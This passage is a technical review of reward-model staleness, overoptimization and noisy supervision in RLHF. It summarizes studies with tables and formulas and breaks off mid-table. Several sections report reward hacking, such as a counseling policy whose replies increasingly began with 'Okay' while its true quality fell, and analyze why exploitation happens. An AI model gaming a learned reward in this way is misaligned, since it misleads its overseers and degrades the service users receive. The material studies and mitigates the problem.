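The warning that accuracy degrades quickly needs to be tested directly, by using a reward model from one date to score comparisons collected later. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report such a test from another Meta project. Starting from Llama 3.1, they trained 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each row of the table is a reward model trained on all the comparisons up to a certain date in 2024, and each column is a batch of comparisons.

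| Training data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy was 15 points lower on comparisons collected less than a month later. Harder pairs cannot easily explain this drop, because reward models trained on the later batches reached 72% to 75% on them. Adding new batches to the training data did not reduce accuracy on old ones. In a second set of comparisons, where annotators chatted with the characters themselves, the September model scored 60.8% on its own batch and 50% to 51% on later ones, which is chance level.

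The table does not isolate the effect of a changing policy, because the annotated conversations and the pool of models that wrote the responses could also change between batches. Comparisons from the same batch may share characters or annotators, which would make a reward model look better on batches it has seen.

Regular updates did not prevent overoptimization within a single round. A reward model preferred the twelfth version's responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from ordinary users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. When Meta released the version to a random group of users, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. The version also used many more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign and aim for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement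 rose again, but the limit is based on a handful of releases. Engagement also differs from quality, since a response can keep a user chatting without being good.

### Optimizing, then asking the expert again

Meta could collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons in a week. When only a few experts can judge a task, developers need to get more from each judgment. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) propose training a policy against a proxy reward model until overoptimization begins. They then collect new expert feedback on the policy's latest responses, update the proxy and repeat the process.

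The experiments tested the idea on two tasks, with a stronger language model in place of the human expert. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, which Claude Opus 4.1 judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research, which Claude Opus 4.5 judged. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each response and scored it out of 100. The proxy and the policy started as the same model.

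To measure success, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgments. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then calculated how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{R_{\text{method}}-R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{expert}}-R_{\text{start}}}$$

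Each $R$ is the expert's average score for a policy before training, after training directly on the expert's scores, or after training with the cheaper method. An untrained proxy, given only the expert's grading instructions, recovered 8% for stories and 39% for research plans before overoptimization began.

In one group of experiments, Ye and Benton updated only the proxy's instructions. They checked the policy with 100 expert judgments every 50 training steps. When the expert's score fell significantly, they used new critiques to write better grading rubrics for the proxy. This recovered about 35% on both tasks, with 50 times fewer expert judgments for stories and 30 times fewer for research plans. For research plans, the method was no better than using the untrained proxy. Almost all the gain came before the second update, and most of the expert judgments were used to choose rubrics and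 watch for overoptimization.

Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's critiques worked much better. Haiku 4.5 recovered the full gain with 10 times fewer expert judgments. The proxy began with 3,000 or 6,000 judgments and received half as many new ones every 250 steps. Qwen3-8B recovered the full gain with 3 times fewer judgments, and about 80% of it with up to 20 times fewer. Ye and Benton updated the proxy on a fixed schedule rather than waiting for overoptimization.

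Both the critiques and the updates mattered. A proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores, with as much data as the best story proxy, led to overoptimization within 200 steps after every update.

Ye and Benton came closer to isolating the value of fresh responses in another test, where they used the proxy from each round to train Qwen3-8B again from the beginning. The second and third proxies recovered the full gain, but the first, which had seen only responses from the untrained policy, did not. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on responses close to the starting policy's, but the later proxies agreed with it more after several hundred steps of training. The later proxies had also trained on more data, so the fresher responses may not account for all of the benefit.

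The expert in these experiments was a language model, so "full performance" means that Claude scored the policy as highly as it would have scored one trained directly on Claude's scores. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Even a tenfold saving could leave many hours of work for human experts. If each critique took half an hour, 10,000 critiques would take 5,000 hours.

### The cost of refreshing

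Repeated rounds require compute as well as labels. In their simulation of these rounds, Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of fixed size, took less compute but worked less well. With four equal rounds, training on everything means processing ten batches, compared with four when using only the latest. In the simulation, the gains flattened after three rounds.

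Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was the safest choice, because policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover. Restarting means repeating the policy's training, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Touvron and colleagues ran PPO for 200 to 400 steps, and each step took about 330 seconds for the 70B model, so one run took roughly 18 to 37 hours.

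Developers also need reliable labels to tell whether a refreshed reward model is better. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then trained a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair. Its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0% on test pairs where all three annotators agreed, but only from 59.0% to 60.2% on test pairs with a single label. One label per pair was enough for training but too noisy to measure most of the improvement.

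Updating the reward model and the policy continuously, as new choices arrive, can reduce the number of labels needed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemma models in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, and with fewer than 20,000 labels they matched ordinary training on 200,000. They extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction with a million labels. Their method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to seek informative comparisons, so fresh data alone does not account for the reduction.

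In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried correcting only the faults that a policy had already exploited, an approach that might require fewer labels. At Sword Health, a health care company, they trained a model to reply to counseling patients, using a reward model based on psychologists' judgments. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Over the full run, the policy's score on an outside counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39, while its reward kept rising.

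The researchers listed 20 such habits and added about 15,000 new pairs to the reward model's original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred response had none of the habits and a high score from the old reward model, while the rejected response had at least one habit. The retrained reward model's test accuracy rose only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits they found in this policy were new.

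No psychologist judged the added pairs, and the researchers retrained the reward model only once, so the experiment does not test the repeated human comparisons that Meta used. It does show that fixing a reward model's known faults can leave others for the policy to exploit. Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of the policy's replies and could add a penalty for a new bad habit. A policy trained with these penalties and the original reward model averaged 3.84 on the benchmark near the end of training. The method avoids retraining the reward model, but another language model has to check every reply for the listed habits, and a habit can be penalized only after it appears in the policy's replies.

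## Reweighting old comparisons to fit the current policy

Collecting new comparisons takes money and time in every round. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept their existing comparisons and changed how much each one counted. If the policy now writes some kind of response far more often than the SFT model did, comparisons of such responses count for more when the reward model is retrained. Statisticians call this importance weighting. The opposite approach is to leave the reward model unchanged and restrict the policy to responses that the comparisons cover.

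### When unlimited old data is not enough

An estimate is consistent if it converges to the right answer as the data grows without limit. Ackermann and colleagues argue that ordinary reward models fail this test once the policy has changed. Training on the SFT model's responses leads to the parameters $\phi_{\text{SFT}}$ that have the lowest average loss on pairs from the SFT model. The current policy needs the parameters $\phi_\theta$ that have the lowest average loss on its own pairs. If $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the loss on the current policy's pairs, then by definition

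$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(\phi_{\text{SFT}})\;\geq\;\mathcal{L}_\theta(\phi_\theta)$$

More comparisons from the SFT model don't close this gap, because they bring the reward model closer to $\phi_{\text{SFT}}$. The policy updates rely on the reward model's scores, so they are generally wrong as well.

The argument assumes, as Ackermann and colleagues state, that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward. If one did, it would have the lowest loss on every policy's responses. Unlimited comparisons from the SFT model would then be enough to find it, as long as the SFT model gave every response some probability.

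Suppose quality rises with length up to 200 words and falls after that, and the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. Most of the SFT model's responses are shorter than 200 words, so the best line slopes upward. For a policy that has learned to write 300 words, the line should slope downward, and giving the few long responses more weight would produce that slope. A reward model that could fit a curve would learn both the rise and the fall from enough unweighted data, and weights would only make its estimate noisier.

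Importance weights may have little effect on large, flexible networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and to recognize paraphrases, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the results early in training, but after enough passes over the data, the results were usually indistinguishable from those without weighting. A network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't have to trade one error against another. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a mathematical account of this behavior. Developers often train reward models for only a pass or two, on labels too inconsistent to fit perfectly, so weights could still matter there.

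### What large weights cost

The weight of a comparison is the probability that the current policy would write both responses, divided by the probability that the SFT model would:

$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The formula leaves out the judge's choice because the judge would choose the same way whichever policy generated the pair. Multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight makes the average over old comparisons an unbiased estimate of the average loss on the current policy's pairs.

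Reweighting can let a few comparisons dominate the rest. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 comparisons of three kinds. We assume for now that both responses in a comparison are of the same kind and that a comparison's weight depends only on how common its kind is.

| Kind | Comparisons | Share of comparisons | Share of policy's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,000 | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |
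| Uncommon | 900 | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Rare | 100 | 1% | 60% | 60 |

After weighting, the 100 rare comparisons supply 60% of the training signal. The effective sample size measures how much information remains. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, defines it as the number of samples times the squared mean of the weights, divided by the mean of their squares:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{364{,}889}\approx 274$$

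The 10,000 old comparisons give about as much precision as 274 new ones from the current policy. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the error here is about six times as large as it would be with 10,000 new comparisons. These figures are only a rough guide because, as *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out, precision also depends on the values being averaged, which the formula ignores.

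The effective sample size is usually even smaller, because each comparison's weight is the product of the ratios for its two responses. If the SFT model draws the two responses independently, the effective sample size falls from 274 to about 7.5. Only about one comparison in the dataset would then contain two rare responses, and it would have a weight of 3,600.

Longer responses make this worse because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) warns that even a moderate shift between policies compounds into extreme weights. If the current policy gives each token of a 100-token response 5% more probability than the SFT model did, the response's ratio is about 130, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 17,000.

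The KL divergence limits how much reweighting can recover. For single responses, the mean squared weight is at least $e^{D_{\text{KL}}}$, so the expected effective sample size is at most about $N/e^{D_{\text{KL}}}$. The 1.3B summarization policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained ended at a divergence of 18. With exact weights and data from the SFT model alone, 66 million responses would give an effective sample size of at most about one.

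Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model converges to the best one for the current policy if the weights have an upper limit $W$. Their bound on its excess loss is proportional to $W$. With $W=60$, 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone is 1.6 times the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative at that sample size.

Reweighting can't make up for a kind of response that is absent from the data, because there is no comparison to weight. Language models give every response some probability, so the formula is always defined, but a finite dataset can still miss rare kinds of response. A kind that makes up one comparison in 100,000 would be missing from about nine in ten datasets of 10,000 comparisons. An average weight well below one is one warning sign, since the weights should average one when the data represents the policy's output.

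Weighting also requires knowing how probable each response was under whatever produced it, a limitation Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. Human-written responses have no such recorded probability, so the method could not directly use the many comparisons in the original Reddit data that included a summary written by the original poster.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Exact correction would mean retraining the reward model after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues retrain it once per round instead:

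1. Sample pairs of responses from the SFT model and have a judge label them.
2. Train a reward model on the pairs, with all weights equal in the first round.
3. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 responses. Measure the KL penalty from the policy at the start of the round, where the reward model should be most accurate.
4. Compute how probable each old response is under the new policy, and train a new reward model on the same comparisons with the new weights.
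5. Reset PPO's value network, which estimates the reward to come, and its optimizer. Then return to step 3.

The first experiment used a toy problem in which a policy chooses a point in a square and the true reward has many peaks. The reward model had only four hidden units, so it met the argument's condition of being too simple to fit the whole reward surface. With exact weights, each new reward model fitted the region around the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best point. Ordinary PPO stalled early.

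In the language model experiments, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 served as the true reward, so no people judged the responses. The SFT model generated 278,496 response pairs, which Skywork labeled. The table shows how often Skywork scored a policy's response above the dataset's reference response. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests.

| Policy | Task | SFT | DPO | Ordinary RL | Two rounds | Three rounds |
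|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Summaries | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Summaries | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Summaries | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Summaries | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B | Chat | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Chat | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

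Ordinary RL means PPO, except with the 6.9B model, where both ordinary RL and the new method used GRPO. Only the first row averages several runs. With three rounds, the new method beat ordinary RL in every row, by 3 to 28 points. Two other baselines did worse on summaries with the 1B model. One, which weights DPO's loss by the policy's probabilities without dividing by the SFT model's, reached 47.0%. The other, which retrains the reward model on the policy's own responses with automatically generated labels, reached 57.1%.

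The gains also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced Skywork as both labeler and judge. PPO scored 57.0%, and three rounds scored 70.4%. A fifth round improved the 1B summarizer only slightly. The extra reward models added modestly to the compute. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 minutes for ordinary PPO.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

The language model experiments did not use exact weights. To limit the variance, Ackermann and colleagues used

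$$\tilde w=\left(\frac{P_\theta}{0.9\,P_{\text{SFT}}+0.1\,P_\theta}\right)^{0.001}$$

where $P_\theta$ and $P_{\text{SFT}}$ are the probabilities of the pair under the two policies. The fraction can never exceed 10, so no comparison's weight can exceed 1.0023. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still has a weight of about 0.90. The retrained reward model therefore sees almost the same data as the first one, with a mild discount on pairs that the policy has moved away from.

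Other changes explain much of the improvement. In single runs with the 1B summarizer, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%. Keeping the first reward model but measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy gave 67.5%. The full method gave 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Its results varied by two or three points between random seeds, so the step from 67.5% to 68.6% could be due to chance. The new KL reference lets the policy move further from the SFT model, but weakening the ordinary penalty did not match the full method.

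None of these ablations retrains the reward model with equal weights. That control matters because a second reward model might stop the policy from exploiting the first one's accidental errors, regardless of the weights. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that differ only by random seed disagree about responses far from their data. Strengthening the weights by raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 also brought no clear benefit. Win rates varied between 70.0% and 74.4% without a trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The experiments support retraining in rounds with a moving KL reference, but they provide little evidence that importance weighting itself caused the gains.

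### Keeping the policy where the data is

An ordinary KL penalty keeps the policy near the SFT model, but the comparisons may give good coverage of some responses far from that model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* proposes Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), which uses the comparisons to set the boundary instead. BSPO gives the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in the reward model's training responses. This output, $b(a\mid s)$, is the predicted probability of token $a$ after text $s$. A token is supported if $b(a\mid s)>0$. Because a network's predictions are never exactly zero, the experiments use a threshold of 0.0001. A response is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token.

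BSPO then changes PPO's value estimates. The target is the usual estimate of future reward after a supported token, and a fixed value lower than any real response would get (−15 in the experiments) after an unsupported one. This teaches the policy to avoid unsupported tokens and is meant to leave the values of supported responses unchanged. For an idealized version, the researchers prove that training improves a supported policy at every step until it reaches the one with the highest learned reward. The proof does not rule out errors in that reward on supported responses.

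To test the definition, the researchers compared responses from PPO training with the initial model's responses and checked the reward model's choices against a gold model. Over three runs, the reward model's accuracy was 72% to 76% for supported responses and 58% to 62% for unsupported ones, which is still better than chance. Length may explain part of the difference, because longer responses are more likely to contain an unsupported token and reward models are known to misjudge length. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, a 100-token response has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a 300-token response about 26%.

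In the main experiments, the policy was Alpaca-7B, the gold model was built on Llama 3 8B, and the three proxy reward models had 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The proxies were trained on 30,000 pairs relabeled by the gold model. With BSPO, both the proxy and gold rewards rose throughout training, while most alternatives overoptimized. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where runs with an ordinary penalty had begun to worsen.

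Another test used GPT-4o as the judge. Responses from plain PPO beat those from the initial model 50.8% of the time after 79 steps, but only 46.8% after 158 steps. Over the same interval, BSPO's win rate rose from 57.5% to 61.5%. In the synthetic setup, thresholds between 0.000001 and 0.0001 worked about equally well, while higher and lower ones slowed improvement.

BSPO cannot remove a bias towards text that the data supports, such as the bias towards lists in the chat experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues. The tokens in a list would probably count as supported, so BSPO would do little to penalize them. The method can also rule out good responses that the comparisons do not cover, and it provides no good way to handle a prompt unlike any in the data.

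The GPT-4o test also included a reward ensemble, which won 53.2% of comparisons with the initial model after 79 steps and 51.8% after 158. It used the lowest score from several reward models. Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average:

$$r_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i\qquad\qquad r_{\text{uncertain}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\text{Var}_i(r_i)$$

Both rules penalize responses on which the reward models disagree. They don't correct an error that all the models share, and they can also lower the scores of good, well-covered responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another approach, in which the reward model also receives the policy's internal activations and can adjust as the policy changes.

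### Low training error and high regret

These methods try to reduce reward errors where the policy goes. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) asks when a low error on the training data is enough to guarantee a good policy. Lukas Fluri, who wrote it with five colleagues, summarized the results on the forum LessWrong. They measure failure by regret, the share of the possible reward that a policy misses:

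$$\text{Reg}(\pi)=\frac{J_{\max}-J(\pi)}{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, and $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values any policy can get. A regret of 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible.

They call a data distribution $D$ safe, for an error tolerance $\epsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, if every reward model whose average error on $D$ is at most $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$. They measure error as a fraction of the true reward's range and assume the policy is optimal for the reward model. $D$ is unsafe if even one reward model within the error tolerance leads to a policy with regret of at least $L$.

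Without a KL penalty, $D$ is unsafe if there is a policy $\pi$ such that

$$\text{Reg}(\pi)\geq L\qquad\text{and}\qquad D(\text{responses that }\pi\text{ can write})<\epsilon$$

The proof constructs a reward model that agrees with the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's responses, which it gives the highest score. Those responses make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data, so the average error stays below $\epsilon$, but the bad policy is optimal under this reward model. In the example with three kinds of response, suppose the rare kind is harmful. A reward model whose error on that 1% equals the full range of the reward has an average error of 0.01. A developer who accepts average errors of up to 0.02 cannot rule out such a reward model.

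Adding data about one kind of harmful response may leave another kind poorly covered. If there are 50 bad policies whose responses don't overlap, the responses of at least one must make up 2% or less of the data, however it is divided. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is safe when there are at least $1/\epsilon$ such policies. They suggest that harmful answers in different languages or odd styles could meet this condition.

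If $D$ gives every response some probability, it is safe for a small enough $\epsilon$. But the guaranteed tolerance is proportional to the probability of the least likely response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token responses, so the least likely one has a probability of at most about $10^{-94}$. No realistic amount of training would make the error that small.

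A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove that comparisons sampled from the reference policy are still unsafe if, for every prompt, that policy gives a low enough probability to some bad response. The formula for the optimal policy shows why. Suppose a bad response has a reference probability $p$ and all other responses have equal scores. The reward model has to overrate the bad one by only

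$$\beta\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

for the policy to write it half the time. With $\beta=0.1$ and $p$ at one in a billion, that is about 2.1 points. Making the response a thousand times rarer raises the required error by only 0.7 points, while its share of the training data falls a thousandfold.

### A bound based on coverage

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, relate the error on the policy's responses to the error on the training data through a coverage coefficient. Let $D_\theta$ be the distribution of the policy's prompts and responses, and $D_{\text{train}}$ that of the reward model's data. The coefficient is

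$$C(\theta)=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta(x,y)}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^2\right]}$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence, like the KL divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, but it is more sensitive to large ratios. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, Tang and colleagues prove that

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[r_\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[r^*]\Big|\;\leq\;C(\theta)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[(r_\phi-r^*)^2\big]}$$

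The left side is the gap between the policy's average learned reward and its average true reward $r^*$. The bound follows from writing the average error on the policy's responses as a weighted average over the training data and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

In the example with three kinds, $C$, the square root of the mean squared weight, is about 6.04. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the training data is 0.05, its average error on the policy's responses can therefore reach 0.30. In this worst case, the reward model is almost exactly right about the common and uncommon kinds and overrates the rare kind by 0.50. $C$ also determines the effective sample size after reweighting, which is $N/C^2$.

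Tang and colleagues conclude that collecting more comparisons of the same kind can reduce the training error, while collecting data closer to the policy's own output reduces the coefficient $C$. They also split $C$ into a factor for changed prompts and one for changed responses, so a developer can tell which kind of data is missing. Their analysis doesn't determine how many comparisons to buy, and developers can't measure the training error directly because comparisons don't reveal the true reward.

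The bound becomes useless when the policy has moved far from the reference policy. If the prompts are the same and the reference policy wrote the training responses, $C$ is at least $e^{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, so a divergence of 18 makes it at least 8,000. Multiplying that by an error of 0.05 gives a bound of 400 on a gap that can't exceed 1. If the policy writes some kind of response that never appears in the data, $C$ is infinite.

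*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) studies a similar problem in a simplified network. It also analyzes weights based on an imperfect proxy reward. These resemble the weights for an optimized policy, which are proportional to $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$ for each response. Errors in the proxy narrow the range of $\beta$ for which its guarantee holds, so reweighting with a flawed reward model can carry over that model's errors.

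### From the worst case to practice

The regret theorems show that a harmful reward model can pass a test of average error, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues stress that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they do not settle how much of the trouble seen in practice comes from the failures they analyze. The measurements on unusual inputs are consistent with this caution, since reward models were still right about 60% of the time on unsupported responses, whereas the constructed reward model would be wrong about every bad response that matters.

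The theorems also assume that training finds the best policy for the reward model. PPO learns only from responses it samples. A response with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.03% chance of appearing in 300,000 samples from a fixed policy, so PPO may never reinforce it, even if the reward model overrates it. Errors that the policy can reach gradually are more dangerous. The policy can add a few words that raise the score, then a few more, until it writes responses that the SFT model would almost never have produced.

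## Demonstrations written in one or two minutes: what noise does and how it can be repaired

SFT uses no reward model, so a policy trained only on demonstrations has no reward errors to exploit, but it can still learn the demonstrators' mistakes. Researchers can seldom count those mistakes in a real dataset, because people make the most mistakes on tasks where the right answer is hard to establish. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) therefore deliberately collected bad demonstrations for tasks with reference answers.

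### Small models and hurried workers

In their first simulation, the researchers used small language models instead of people to write demonstrations. They trained Gemma 2B, an open Google model, on correct demonstrations and had it answer new prompts. They then used its answers, including the mistakes, as demonstrations for a larger policy. The tasks were grade-school math problems (GSM8K), database queries in SQL (BIRD), and a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the policy should refuse (SaferPaca). The larger policy was Mistral 7B for math and instructions and Llama 3 70B for SQL. In a fourth setting, Mistral 7B wrote the math demonstrations for Llama 3 70B.

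The small models also supplied the comparisons. Ye and colleagues trained a second copy of each small model to choose between two responses. Each training pair contained a correct demonstration and a worse answer from a partly trained version of the same small model. These judges were also unreliable, and they had never trained on responses from the larger policy.

In the second simulation, online workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and the researchers trained Llama 3 70B on those answers. Each worker had 15 instructions and between one and two minutes to answer each one, and could not look anything up. Workers who compared responses were told to spend about 30 seconds on each pair.

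### Better than the teacher

In all four model-based settings, the policy was more accurate than the demonstrations it had trained on, but far less accurate than the same policy trained on correct demonstrations.

OpenAI researchers had already found this pattern in classification and called it weak-to-strong generalization. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family (the students) on labels from much smaller models (the supervisors), as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They measured the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's lead over its supervisor divided by the lead it would have had if trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student reaches 75%, but would have reached 90% with correct labels, the PGR is 0.5. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4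 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. When predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can beat its supervisor because pretraining has already given it most of the ability it needs, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. With more training, however, the student also learns the supervisor's errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest difference in size.

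### Random and systematic errors

A student copies more of its supervisor's mistakes when they follow a pattern. Suppose a supervisor labels yes-or-no questions and gets 30% of them wrong at random. A student that learns the labels' frequencies gives the right answer a 70% probability on every question, and if it always picks the more likely answer, it makes no mistakes. If the supervisor instead gets the longest 30% of questions wrong, the student can learn to answer long questions wrongly.

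Burns and colleagues tested how different kinds of label errors affect a student model, in this case a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal features for science questions. They made one set of labels with a supervisor that used only some of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly. The student did little better than this supervisor. A second set had just as many errors, but at random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the first set, the student removed those but kept the systematic ones, recovering roughly the accuracy of the original supervisor.

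A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified student that learns from several supervisors. The best weights to give the supervisors depend on which of their errors pass to the student, and weights based on the errors alone can do far worse.

Experiments that use small models in place of human supervisors may understate the danger from human errors. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably have learned much about human behavior in pretraining, which could make human mistakes easier for them to imitate than a small model's. Ye and colleagues' study partly addresses this concern because its errors come from hurried human workers.

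### Why DPO did not repair the damage

Preference training could in principle correct what the policy learned from bad demonstrations. Ye and colleagues ran several rounds of DPO, with the small model judging pairs of the policy's responses. Accuracy barely improved in any of the four settings and sometimes fell.

They then replaced the judge on the math task with an oracle that checked each answer against the correct one. With the oracle's comparisons, DPO did improve the policy trained on noisy demonstrations. So bad demonstrations alone did not make DPO useless, but combining them with bad comparisons did.

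The researchers attribute the failure to the KL penalty, whose strength in DPO is set by $\beta$. As in reinforcement learning, the policy that DPO aims for multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the score that the comparisons imply. Suppose the judge prefers the correct answer 60% of the time on one kind of problem and the wrong answer 60% of the time on another. The odds between the two answers then change by a factor of

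$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)=1.5^{1/\beta}$$

in whichever direction the judge favors. Say the SFT model has learned a mistake on the first kind of problem and gets only 10% right, but gets 90% right on the second. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 58, so accuracy rises to 86% on the first kind and falls to 14% on the second. With $\beta=1$, the factor is 1.5, and accuracy changes only to 14% and 86%. A weak penalty corrects the old mistake and introduces a new one, while a strong penalty leaves both kinds of problem almost as they were.

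The experiments showed the same trade-off. A weak penalty gave the largest gains with the oracle but led to overoptimization with the unreliable judge, where DPO helped only within a narrow range of penalty strengths.

The researchers got these results after keeping only the 15% of comparisons about which the judge was most confident, because using all of them gave a math accuracy of 32% after one round instead of 36%. Other work has had more success with selected or weighted comparisons. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a policy trained with 20% of the human annotations, weighted by a weak model's confidence, outperformed one trained with standard DPO on all the annotations.

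The responses in a comparison also don't have to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, report that preference training on pairs of weak responses can make a policy better than either response. They attribute this to the difference in quality between the two, so the training needs labels that usually identify the better response, which Ye and colleagues' judge often failed to do.

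### Replacing demonstrations instead

Ye and colleagues propose using the same comparisons to correct the demonstrations. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a copy of the base model on each.
2. Have each of these two models answer the prompts in the other half.
3. Where the new answer differs enough from the existing demonstration, ask the judge which is better. In math and SQL, this means a different final answer or query result. For instructions, it means the half of the pairs whose texts are least similar.
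4. Replace the demonstration if the judge prefers the new answer, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset.
5. Fine-tune the base model from scratch on the updated dataset.

The split in the first step, which the researchers call cross-labeling, keeps a model from answering prompts whose demonstrations it was trained on, because it might repeat those demonstrations, mistakes included. A model trained on the other half has not seen those particular mistakes, but it may still make them if they are systematic, since the other half then contains similar examples.

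ILR also avoids the trade-off in the KL penalty. The policy can change a great deal because each round starts again from the base model. The judge's errors do less harm because a wrong choice adds one bad demonstration to the dataset, and the policy is never trained to raise the judge's score. Choosing between two samples from the same model produces a KL divergence of at most about 0.19, so each choice exploits the judge only slightly.

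ILR improved on the SFT model more than DPO did in all four model-based settings. The table gives accuracy on the math task with Gemma 2B as supervisor and Mistral 7B as policy.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
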